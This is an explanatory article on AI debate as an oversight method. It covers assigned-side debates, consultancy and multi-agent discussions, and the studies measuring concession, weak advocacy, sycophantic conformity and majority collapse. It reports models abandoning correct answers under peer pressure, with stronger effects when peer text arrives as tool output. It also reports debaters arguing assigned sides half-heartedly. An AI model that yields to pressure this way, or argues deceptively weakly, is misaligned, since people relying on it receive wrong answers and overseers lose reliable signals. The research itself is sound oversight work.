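# Concession, conformity and weak advocacy when language models are assigned opposing sides

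## What it means to give a language model a side

In research on artificial intelligence, "debate" means having two or more language models (programs that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) argue about a question before anyone settles on an answer. People use it to get better answers than a single model gives, or to catch errors in answers that they cannot check for themselves. Both uses depend on real disagreement when there is something to disagree about. Experiments since 2023 have found that the disagreement is often weaker than it looks, as models drift to a shared answer, yield to an opponent, or argue half-heartedly for a claim they take to be false.

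The wish for an opponent comes partly from how these models are trained. Developers train most assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that would score well. This makes models helpful and discourages falsehoods that raters can recognise. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot recognise falsehoods, RLHF only teaches a model to sound truthful. One documented result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a view because the user holds it, whatever the evidence. A person who consults one such model has little to check its answer against. If two models of equal ability argue opposing sides, and each wins by showing that the other is wrong, each has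 an incentive to expose what the other hides or gets wrong.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this into a proposal for training AI systems, and illustrated it with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer, and the human judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater tells the judge a relevant fact because it helps their own case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treat as something to test in each setting.

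Debate also depends on both players trying to win. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and its result is evidence about the rest of the tree only if each player chose the strongest reply available. Irving and his co-authors compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can learn something about the opening move by counting the final score, provided that the players were strong. If Bob had known about the expedited passport and kept quiet, the judge would have booked Alaska just as confidently.

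### Two procedures with one name

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "debate". Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates "two related but distinct purposes": helping a judge assess answers, and helping a group of models produce a better answer together. Agreement plays opposite roles in the two procedures, so they need different names.

In an *assigned-side debate*, the organiser tells each of two models which answer to defend. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks the winner. The judge usually knows less than the debaters. In an *answer-revising discussion*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may change their own. No model is assigned a side, and no judge is needed because the group's answer is whatever its members converge on or vote for. Many papers call this second procedure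 "multi-agent debate".

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the discussion its usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Copies of a model answer independently, then each sees the others' answers and is asked to update its own. The cycle repeats, usually with three copies and two rounds. In one example, a school problem about gems in a treasure chest, the first copy answered 225 and the second 595, the correct answer. After reading the second copy's work, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later it wrote that it agreed with the second and gave 595. On arithmetic problems, the procedure raised accuracy from 67% for a single model to 82%, while a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's answers reached 69%. Du and colleagues were aiming at "a single common answer", so the convergence was a success, but they remarked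 that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of instruction tuning or RLHF.

An assigned-side debate fails to serve its purpose if both debaters end up supporting the same answer. No one then argues for the other answer, so the judge learns little more than they would from a single adviser.

### From free choice to assigned sides

In the game that Irving and his co-authors proposed, two players choose their own answers, which may be identical, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making statements, and each tries to persuade a human judge that it gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and his co-authors saw the free choice of answer as a strength because no player would be rewarded simply for fooling the judge, and developers would not be explicitly training models to deceive. They hoped that two well-trained players would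 both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could.

Their own first experiment instead assigned the sides, making one program honest and the other a liar. Both programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed in turn. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, against 59.4% when it saw six pixels picked at random. Fixing the roles tested the theory, because if an honest player beats any liar, a player free to choose would do best to be honest. For debates between people, the experimenters suggested drawing sides at random, since two people might both prefer to be honest, which would leave nothing to test.

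By 2023, debates in language usually had assigned sides. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda shared with New York University in which two debaters each try to make a judge choose "their assigned answer" to a question with two possible answers. Michael and colleagues ran such debates between people, many of them competitive student debaters, and introduced *consultancy*, the comparison condition that most later studies use. In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Judges chose correctly in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of people.

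Assigning sides makes the results easier to measure cleanly. The experimenter knows the right answer, and exactly half of the advocacy supports the wrong one, so a judge gains nothing by trusting a speaker by default. But one model then has to argue for a false answer, which its training has discouraged.

Some later designs give models back some choice of side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes an "open consultancy", in which the consultant picks its own answer, and an "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and a second is assigned to oppose it. In the open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge equally well whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. In the open debate, the judge did slightly worse than in the consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, and much better when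 it had chosen wrongly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a solution that another model had proposed. They object that "forced false advocacy" can make consultancy an artificially weak baseline, which would make debate look better by comparison. In their own tests, on programming and logic puzzles, adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave models opposing rewards without assigning either one an answer to defend. They used self-play, in which a model is trained by competing against copies of itself. One copy solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, and the critic received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solver.

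Designs that leave a critic free to agree spare a model from defending an answer it rejects. But the critic may agree with a wrong answer, and then no model argues for the other one. Anyone who wants the best case for each of two given answers still has to assign those answers to models.

### A debate about a story

The best-known experiment with assigned sides is by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), which the judge does not read. This difference in knowledge represents the one between an expert system and its human overseer. Because the stories are old and obscure, the judge cannot rely on general knowledge. A question about the story comes with two possible answers, the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer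 that earlier readers found most tempting. Each copy is told to defend one of the answers, under nearly identical instructions.

The debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and a program marks every quotation that matches the text exactly. The judge is told to trust only the marked quotations, then reads the transcript and chooses a side.

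In one debate, both answers had a girl called Teena going on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. In the correct answer, they looked for uranium, found none and had lunch; in the distractor, Eddie taught her about isotopes along the way. The debater defending the distractor produced a genuine quotation in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. The other debater replied that he gives this explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. In the last round, the first debater stopped claiming that the lesson took place on the hike and spoke instead of Teena's "continual education" throughout the story. A lone consultant could have shown the judge the same quotation with no opponent to point out that it came from the dinner. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the first debater's retreat was the best possible defence of a false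 answer or whether the debater was arguing less hard than it could.

| What the judge had to go on | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The consultancy row averages the judge's accuracy over sessions in which the consultant defended the right answer and sessions in which it defended the wrong one. If the consultant persuaded the judge every time, the judge would therefore score 50%, and the model judges did not score far above that. A model judge that could read the story itself scored about 92%.

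Khan and colleagues also needed a measure of how good a debater is, and borrowed the *Elo rating* from chess. It turns wins and losses into a skill score on which only differences count. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a fraction of their debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Debaters with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins about 64% of the time. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers in between. The rating requires no answer key, and it measures how well a debater persuades a particular judge rather than whether it is right. Researchers who have the key can calculate separate ratings for a model defending correct answers and defending incorrect ones.

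These figures are from 2024, for debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo and a task in which the judge lacked the text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments, and hid no document from the judge. They recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the table, but the large gain for model judges in 2024 does not extend to every kind of question.

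### Which failure belongs to which procedure

A debate with assigned sides fails when a debater does not defend its side properly. The most obvious case is *concession*, where a debater says or implies that the opposing side is right. Khan and colleagues saw this often in debaters assigned the wrong answer. A *self-defeating argument* appears to support the assigned answer but admits or hints that the answer is wrong. In *weak advocacy*, the model argues its assigned side less persuasively than it argues the side it believes, without any admission or hint in the wording.

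To detect weak advocacy, an experimenter has to know the model's *prior belief*, meaning the answer it gives consistently when nobody has assigned it a side. The answer key doesn't reveal this, because a model may believe a wrong answer and defend it as strongly as it can. To measure prior beliefs, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put each question to a model five times, then reworded it, and dropped the questions on which the rewording changed a model's answer. Weak advocacy remains a concern with stronger models. In its 2026 experiment, the same group required each debater to follow a fixed line of reasoning because it feared that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise converge on one position expressed in different words.

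In a discussion where models may revise their answers, no model has a side to abandon, and the organiser may want models to change their minds. The characteristic failure is *conformity*, in which a model adopts a peer's answer but would have kept its own if it hadn't seen the peer's. The harm shows in the group's majority answer, which discussion can change from correct to wrong (*collapse*) as well as from wrong to correct (*correction*). Concession and conformity can look identical, since in both a model writes that another model is right, but concession breaks the rule that a model must defend its assigned side, while conformity misuses the permission to revise an answer.

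Calling a changed answer conformity also implies that the model would have kept its original answer if it hadn't seen a peer's, and a transcript cannot show that. The copy that first counted 225 gems might have found its mistake on a second attempt without its neighbour's help. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term strict conformity only when a model keeps its answer in a *no-peer control*, where it reconsiders the question without seeing anyone else's answer, but switches to a peer's answer after seeing it.

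## How to tell conformity from correction and from mere re-answering

A no-peer control matters because language models generate text partly at random and often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same graduate-level science questions three times with its randomness set to zero, and two answers to the same question still differed 22.4% of the time.

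### Asking again without a peer

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. On most questions all five copies agreed. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which at least one copy differed, which gave them 5,200 cases, each consisting of one copy's answer to one question. They then put the question to that copy again under three conditions:

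- *Self-reflection*: the model sees the question and its own earlier answer. This is the no-peer control.
- *Stance-only*: the model also sees which answers the other four copies chose.
- *Full reasoning*: the model also sees the reasoning behind those answers.

Each condition used a separate request that started from the same first answer, so no condition could influence another. Every prompt asked the model to reconsider the question, and none mentioned a majority or a consensus.

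In the control, the model changed its answer in 1,923 of the 5,200 cases (37%) without seeing any peer's answer. It kept its answer in the other 3,277. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers, and Hao and colleagues count only these 960 as strict conformity. In another 487, it kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but adopted a peer's when it could also read their reasoning. It never changed its answer in 1,687 cases. The remaining 143 fit none of these patterns, mostly because the model moved to an answer that no peer had given.

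The model changed its answer in 2,436 cases after it saw its peers' answers. In more than half of those cases (1,342), it also changed its answer in the control. Without the control, an observer might have attributed all 2,436 changes to conformity. The strict count is about two-fifths of that number.

Even the strict count is uncertain. Hao and colleagues ran the control once per case, so the count can overstate conformity by including a model with an unstable answer that kept it in the control and changed it with peers present, both by chance. The count can also miss conformity, because it excludes a model that changed its answer when alone but would have followed its peers anyway. Running the control several times per question would show how large these errors are.

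The wording of the control prompt affects how often a model changes its answers. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer the science questions again, it changed 8.8% of its answers, but when they asked it to reconsider, it changed 16.7%. If the control prompt asked the model to answer again and the discussion prompt asked it to reconsider, the difference would look like peer influence. Both prompts should also present the earlier answer as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to keep its earlier answer when it could see it, but this tendency disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model.

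Experimenters have to run the control separately for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when re-answering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made its answers more stable.

Peers' messages also make the prompt longer, which might affect a model whatever the messages contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with a placebo, in which each model read reasoning about unrelated problems. They used teams of ten copies of a small model and three rounds of answers. On hard arithmetic, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answering once was right 25.6% of the time, and a team that discussed the problems was right 58.8% of the time. A team whose members only reconsidered their own answers (self-correction) reached 61.0%, and a team that read the irrelevant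 reasoning reached 63.2%, so comparing discussion only with a single answer would overstate its effect. The placebo texts contained sound arithmetic, which may have helped. Across six pairings of a model with a test, discussion was never more accurate than self-correction, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Studies without a control in which models re-answer alone can show that accuracy fell during a discussion, but not that the peers caused the fall. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), one copy of Llama-3.1-8B and two of the weaker Mistral-7B discussed general-knowledge questions, and the group's accuracy dropped from 40% to 28%. Across the paper's experiments, models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The group would have done better to vote without discussion, but since no model re-answered alone, some of the loss may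 have come from asking the models again.

### Which changes helped

Conformity can correct a wrong answer, since the peer may be right. Hao and colleagues therefore sort every change by whether the answer was correct before and after.

| When the model changed its answer | Right to wrong (harmful) | Wrong to right (beneficial) | Wrong to wrong (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again with no peer | 452 | 727 | 744 |
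| On seeing peers' answers (strict conformity) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Strict conformity changed slightly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. About a third of these changes had no effect on accuracy, though such changes can make a group look more united.

These counts depend on whether any peer had the right answer. In 1,811 cases GPT-4o had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control, and in 891 of those no peer had the right answer either. In the other 920, the model adopted the right answer 349 times, or 38%. It gave up a right answer in 295 of 1,466 cases, or 20%. Part of that gap reflects how many peers shared the model's own answer. The model abandoned a right answer 68% of the time when no peer shared it, but only 6% of the time when three of its four peers did. After adjusting for this support, Hao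 and colleagues put beneficial adoption at 33% and harmful adoption at 24%, so GPT-4o still moved towards the right answer more readily than away from it when a peer had found it.

To test the effect of support, they took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. With no correct peer, the model ended up right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer against three wrong ones raised this only to 14.0%, while two raised it to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that the starting position also mattered in logic puzzles. Models that began in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time, but models facing a wrong majority differed widely in whether they could overturn it.

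Reading a peer's reasoning gives a model a chance to check it, but in the last row of the table it did slightly more harm than good. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed models one peer with a wrong answer, using questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time, and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible argument. The argument also raised adoption by DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 20% to 37% and by Qwen3-Plus from 23% to 54%. Compared with the bare answer, vague text that did not address the question made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but a model changing its answer after reading an argument does not prove that the argument was sound.

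### What the group gained

On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 42.2% of the time after self-reflection and 45.9% after reading its peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, a user who takes the majority answer would not have noticed the difference.

| Procedure | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy answers once | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five copies answer and vote | 76.22% | 3,500 |
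| Vote after self-reflection | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens than self-reflection and made the majority vote no more accurate. In 107 cases the majority was right only after reading peers' reasoning, and in another 107 it was right only after self-reflection. Individual copies could still improve on average, because a dissenter who joins a majority that is already right raises the average without changing the vote. The difference in accuracy between the two votes is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely for these models and questions, at least after a single round.

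### The transition table

Accuracy can be the same before and after a discussion because nothing changed or because gains and losses cancelled out. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) separates these possibilities by comparing the majority answer to each question before and after the discussion. Three copies of one model discuss each question for three rounds. The worked example uses GLM-4.6 on 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

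| | Majority right afterwards | Majority wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right at first | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Majority wrong at first | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy before the discussion was 152 out of 200, or 76.0%, and afterwards it was 151 out of 200, or 75.5%. The difference always equals

(corrections − collapses) / number of questions,

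which here is (5 − 6) / 200, or −0.5 percentage points. Behind that half point, the majority's correctness changed on 11 questions.

Collapse should be measured as a share of the majorities that were correct before discussion, and correction as a share of those that were wrong. With GLM-4.6, 6 of 152 correct majorities became wrong, a collapse rate of 3.9%, and 5 of 48 wrong ones became correct, a correction rate of 10.4%. Accuracy fell despite the higher correction rate, because about three times as many majorities had started out correct. For a given collapse rate, the more accurate a model is before discussion, the higher its correction rate must be for discussion to improve accuracy.

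Counting how often models revise their answers cannot replace this table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate in discussion, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

The table compares discussion with an immediate vote, so it also needs a control in which models revise without peers. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues gave two sets of copies the same first answers, then had one set discuss them and the other revise privately. Over twelve pairings of a model with a question set, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than discussion. Much of this gap came from ties, which the researchers had counted as wrong. Three copies revising privately can end with three different answers, whereas discussion tends to bring them together. When a tie that included the right answer earned partial credit, private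 revision ranged from 1.6 points worse than discussion to 0.4 points better. Peers therefore helped slightly more here than in the experiments by Hao and colleagues or Bertalanič and Fortuna, which used different models, prompts and group sizes. The benefit of peers is evidently so small that whether it appears depends on how ties are scored.

### How often discussions collapse, and when

Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 discussions of MMLU-Pro questions by six models. The majority first turned wrong in round one in 149 collapses (59%), in round two in 47, and in round three in 57. Checking only the first round would therefore miss 41% of collapses.

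Collapse rates differed greatly between model families. The next table covers a wider set of 14 models and gives the share of correct majorities that each family lost, averaged over its models.

| Family | Models | Correct majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2% |
| Meta | 1 | 8.5% |
| Phi | 1 | 10.2% |
| Qwen | 6 | 25.1% |

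The figure for Qwen is misleading. Four of its six models mostly stopped before stating a final answer, apparently because they reached a length limit, and the scoring program then guessed an answer from the unfinished text. When Li and colleagues reran these four with extended reasoning switched off, their collapse rates fell from 22–48% to 2.4–6.5%. The new figures would bring the Qwen family average to about 4%, below Meta and Phi. The question sets also differed between models, and the researchers favoured questions on which a model changed its answers easily, so the table is a poor guide to how often these models would collapse on ordinary questions.

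Extended reasoning did not remove the problem when models had room to finish. Both collapses and corrections occurred in all eleven further runs with reasoning models. Raising the reasoning effort of one of these models, gpt-oss-20b, from low to medium reduced collapses from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49 across 2,000 questions.

Li and colleagues also looked for warning signs of collapse. Before any discussion, they gave each model eight counterarguments per question and recorded how often it changed its answer. Families that changed their answers more often tended to collapse more often in discussion, with a rank correlation of 0.89 over the seven families. The accuracy of the initial majorities predicted collapse almost as well and required no extra test. For individual discussions, disagreement among the copies' first answers was the better predictor.

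### Why stopping all change is a bad remedy

If collapses tend to start early and disagreement predicts them, an organiser might want to stop the discussion and keep the first majority answer. Li and colleagues call this freezing and tested it on 6,525 recorded discussions among copies of four open models. Freezing every discussion would have prevented all 251 collapses. It would also have prevented 804 corrections, for a net loss of 553 correct answers and a drop in accuracy of 8.5 percentage points.

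Some users may mind a collapse more than they value a correction. With 804 corrections and 251 collapses, freezing breaks even only if a collapse is 3.2 times as bad as a correction is good. This threshold varies by model. It is about 9.2 for Qwen3-4B, which had 461 corrections and 50 collapses, and about 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which had 98 and 86. All four models started with wrong majorities on roughly half of their questions or more, so there was plenty to correct. Some of the 804 corrections might also have happened without peers, through private revision, which freezing also prevents.

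More selective rules did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues built one that froze a discussion when the models' responses to the counterarguments suggested a high risk of collapse. They tuned it on some models for use on another, but the best setting never froze anything, because every setting that froze discussions lost more correct answers than it saved. Another rule restored the first answer whenever the majority changed in round one. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, but all the collapses in that set came from the four Qwen models with unfinished answers. After the rerun, the same rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

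Hao and colleagues told language models to change an answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others had chosen differently. They gave this instruction in the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted that adoption of a peer's answer was most likely. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The statistical model predicted adoption fairly well but was much worse at predicting when it would be harmful.

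The researchers also used the answer key to select models that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of losing it. In that group, the same instruction raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. An organiser with the key would not need the discussion, but a partial substitute for the key, such as a program that tests code or a source that settles a factual dispute, could help separate the changes of answer worth blocking from those worth keeping.

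### How far these measurements reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of options and a known answer. On an open question, such as whether a policy is wise, two differently worded answers can mean the same thing, and there may be no answer key to distinguish a collapse from a correction. The no-peer control still works on such questions because it only requires someone to judge whether an answer changed.

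The main experiments also used copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. This helps explain why half of the steadily wrong copies of GPT-4o had no correct peer. Different models might correct one another more often, but Li and colleagues tried only three mixed groups, on 200 questions each. The net gain ranged from 0 to 14 questions under one treatment of ties and from 7 to 22 under another. Copies of a more consistent model may have little to discuss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with itself on only 141 of 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o on the same questions.

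Debaters in an assigned-side debate do not vote, but the transition table can record the judge's answers before and after the judge reads the arguments. In the matching control, the judge answers twice without reading anything in between.

### What to log

- The exact model versions, prompts, randomness settings and length limits.
- Each model's first answer, before it sees any other, and how the group was split.
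- In an assigned-side debate, each debater's assigned answer and its prior belief, and the judge's answer before reading.
- Every message and every answer in every round, with a note of what each model could see.
- The answers from a no-peer control that starts from the same first answers and uses the same wording, preferably run more than once.
- The correct answer, if anyone knows it, and all four cells of the transition table.
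- Ties, unfinished answers and unreadable answers, with the rule for scoring them.
- The tokens used by the discussion and by the control.
- For any rule that blocks changes, the collapses it prevented and the corrections it lost.

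## Why models in discussion drift to a shared answer

In 2023, Du and colleagues suspected that RLHF or instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) had made their models "agreeable". They did not test this, but they found that changing the prompt made the models less agreeable. With one prompt, they asked each copy of GPT-3.5 for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents". With a slightly longer prompt, they asked it to use those opinions "as additional advice", which encouraged it to trust its own solution more. The copies given the longer prompt took more rounds to agree, and their final answer was more often right.

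When many copies of a model independently gave the same fact, it was very difficult to talk any of them out of it, whatever the prompt. When they gave different facts, each copy expressed high confidence in its own answer when asked, but they quickly switched to a shared one. The shared answer tended to be more accurate, but it was sometimes wrong, and the copies still affirmed it confidently.

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) described a similar weakness in conversations with a user. ChatGPT answered problems in mathematics, common sense and logic, and the user argued for a different answer. In a significant share of cases, ChatGPT gave up a correct answer, often in response to an absurd argument.

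Neither experiment shows why a model gives in. It might defer to the number of speakers who disagree with it, or to a particular kind of speaker. Wrong reasoning might persuade it, or it might have had low confidence in its answer from the start. Its training might have taught it to please others. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies, and later experiments have tried to separate them.

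### The number of peers who disagree

Wynn and colleagues let groups of three models discuss questions for two rounds, then compared the final vote with a vote on the first answers. They tried ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell after discussion in all ten combinations on commonsense questions, in seven on general-knowledge questions, and in four on school mathematics. Having a majority of stronger models in the group did not prevent the decline.

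| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |

Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral roughly doubled the loss. The losses in the GPT-4o-mini groups are small compared with the standard errors, which are mostly one to three percentage points. The evidence that a weak model can worsen a stronger majority's performance therefore comes mainly from the Llama groups.

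A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, as was GPT-4o in the experiments by Hao and colleagues. The model may have deferred because it was outnumbered, or it may have reasonably inferred that it had made a mistake, since a model that disagrees with usually reliable peers is more likely to be wrong. To find out how much the number of disagreeing peers matters in itself, an experimenter has to control what the peers say.

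Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, prepared the peers' side of the conversation in advance. They took 400 questions on history, government and philosophy that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with a probability above 80%. They then showed it the same questions with arguments for a wrong answer, obtained from three other models. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so that the model's next output had to be a letter. They inferred from its internal activity at that point whether it was closer to the right or the wrong answer. When three named models all argued for the wrong answer, Llama switched to it on 76% of the questions.

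With four peers, Llama switched its answer on fewer than 13% of the questions as long as at least one peer argued for the right answer. When all four were wrong, the rate rose to 80%. Switching also jumped in groups of five and six when every peer was wrong, although a lone dissenter prevented slightly less of it as the group grew. A dissenter was almost as effective without an argument. In a group of three, one peer who argued for the right answer reduced switching from 76% to 5%, and one who merely stated it reduced switching to 13%.

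Much of the pressure on Llama to change its answer came from a single sentence saying that the opposing arguments agreed. When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the three wrong arguments as unlabelled "perspectives", Llama changed its answer on 36% of the questions. Adding a line that said all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%. Claiming a larger majority did not increase the effect. The rate was 82% with "3 out of 3 sources" and 65% with "100 out of 100 sources", perhaps because the prompt showed only three.

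An organiser can easily leave such a line out, and probably should. But Llama also switched on 64% of the questions in a condition with no peers, where the prompt simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct. Some of the apparent deference to a group may therefore be a response to any confident statement placed just before the answer.

Drift does not require a large group either. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed copies of Qwen2.5-7B the answers of either nine peers or two. With nine peers, copies adopted the most common answer 73% of the time on hard arithmetic and 86% of the time on hard multiple-choice questions. With two, the rates were 69% and 77%. These rates overstate conformity, since some copies might have reached the same answer alone, but most of the effect was present with only two peers.

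### Who gives the answer

In most discussions, the prompt labels each answer as the model's own or a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether these labels affect the outcome. Five copies of a model answered each question, and each copy then saw its own answer and that of one peer. When the two differed, the researchers counted how often the copy switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own.

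They describe the choice with a simple model of belief. Before the exchange, a copy gives its own answer a certain amount of belief, a_own, and the peer's answer another amount, a_peer. Reading the two answers adds a weight to each, w_own and w_peer. The probability of giving an answer is its belief plus its weight, divided by the total T for all possible answers:

P(follow the peer) = (a_peer + w_peer) / T

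P(keep own answer) = (a_own + w_own) / T

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T.

The difference in *a* reflects the copy's prior belief, and the difference in *w* reflects how much more weight it puts on an answer because of its source. Since the copies are identical, neither has better answers on average, so the difference in *a* should cancel out over many questions. Any remaining gap should come from the labels and disappear when they are removed.

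Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, labels showing which answer was the model's own and which was its peer's moved the model towards its peer. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B followed its peer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own answer in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without them. The two exceptions to the overall pattern both involved Mistral-7B. On school mathematics, it kept its own answer in 54% of disagreements and followed its peer in 23%.

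An even split does not show that a model is weighing the evidence, because a model choosing at random would produce one too. The effect on right and wrong answers is more informative. On the medical questions, Choi and colleagues found that removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but replace a wrong answer with a peer's right one only 15% less often. The pattern was similar in most other pairings, so anonymity usually prevents a larger share of harmful changes than of useful corrections.

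On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B kept its own answer in 55% of disagreements and followed the peer in 39%, even when the prompt did not label whose answer was whose. If the belief model were exactly right, those figures would be nearly equal. Something other than the labels, perhaps the order in which the answers appear, must also influence the choice.

Model names seem to matter less than whether a message is presented as the model's own or someone else's. In the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo, Llama switched no more often when the prompt named the three models than when it called them "perspectives", as long as both versions said the three agreed. Where the messages appeared in the conversation made a much larger difference. Chat software divides a conversation into turns for the user, the model's own earlier replies, and the output of tools such as a search engine. Kumarappan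 and Mujoo put the same arguments into each kind of turn, and also compared persuasive arguments with deliberately weak, almost nonsensical ones.

| How the peers' wrong answers reached Llama | Switched, strong arguments | Switched, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn, unlabelled, no claim of agreement | 35.8% | 10.3% |
| User's turn, unlabelled, "all three agree" | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| User's turn, named models, "all three agree" | 75.8% | 30.3% |
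| Model's own earlier turns, "all three agree" | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Output of a tool, "all three agree" | 98.0% | 99.8% |

When the peers' messages appeared in the model's own turns or in tool output, the peers could sway the model without being unanimous. With three of four peers wrong, Llama switched on 60% of the questions when the messages were in its own turns and on 77% when they were in tool output, compared with 13% when they were in the user's turn. Two systems with identical wording could therefore behave very differently, so anyone who connects models with software should check which turn the peers' messages end up in.

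### Persuasive reasoning and long prompts

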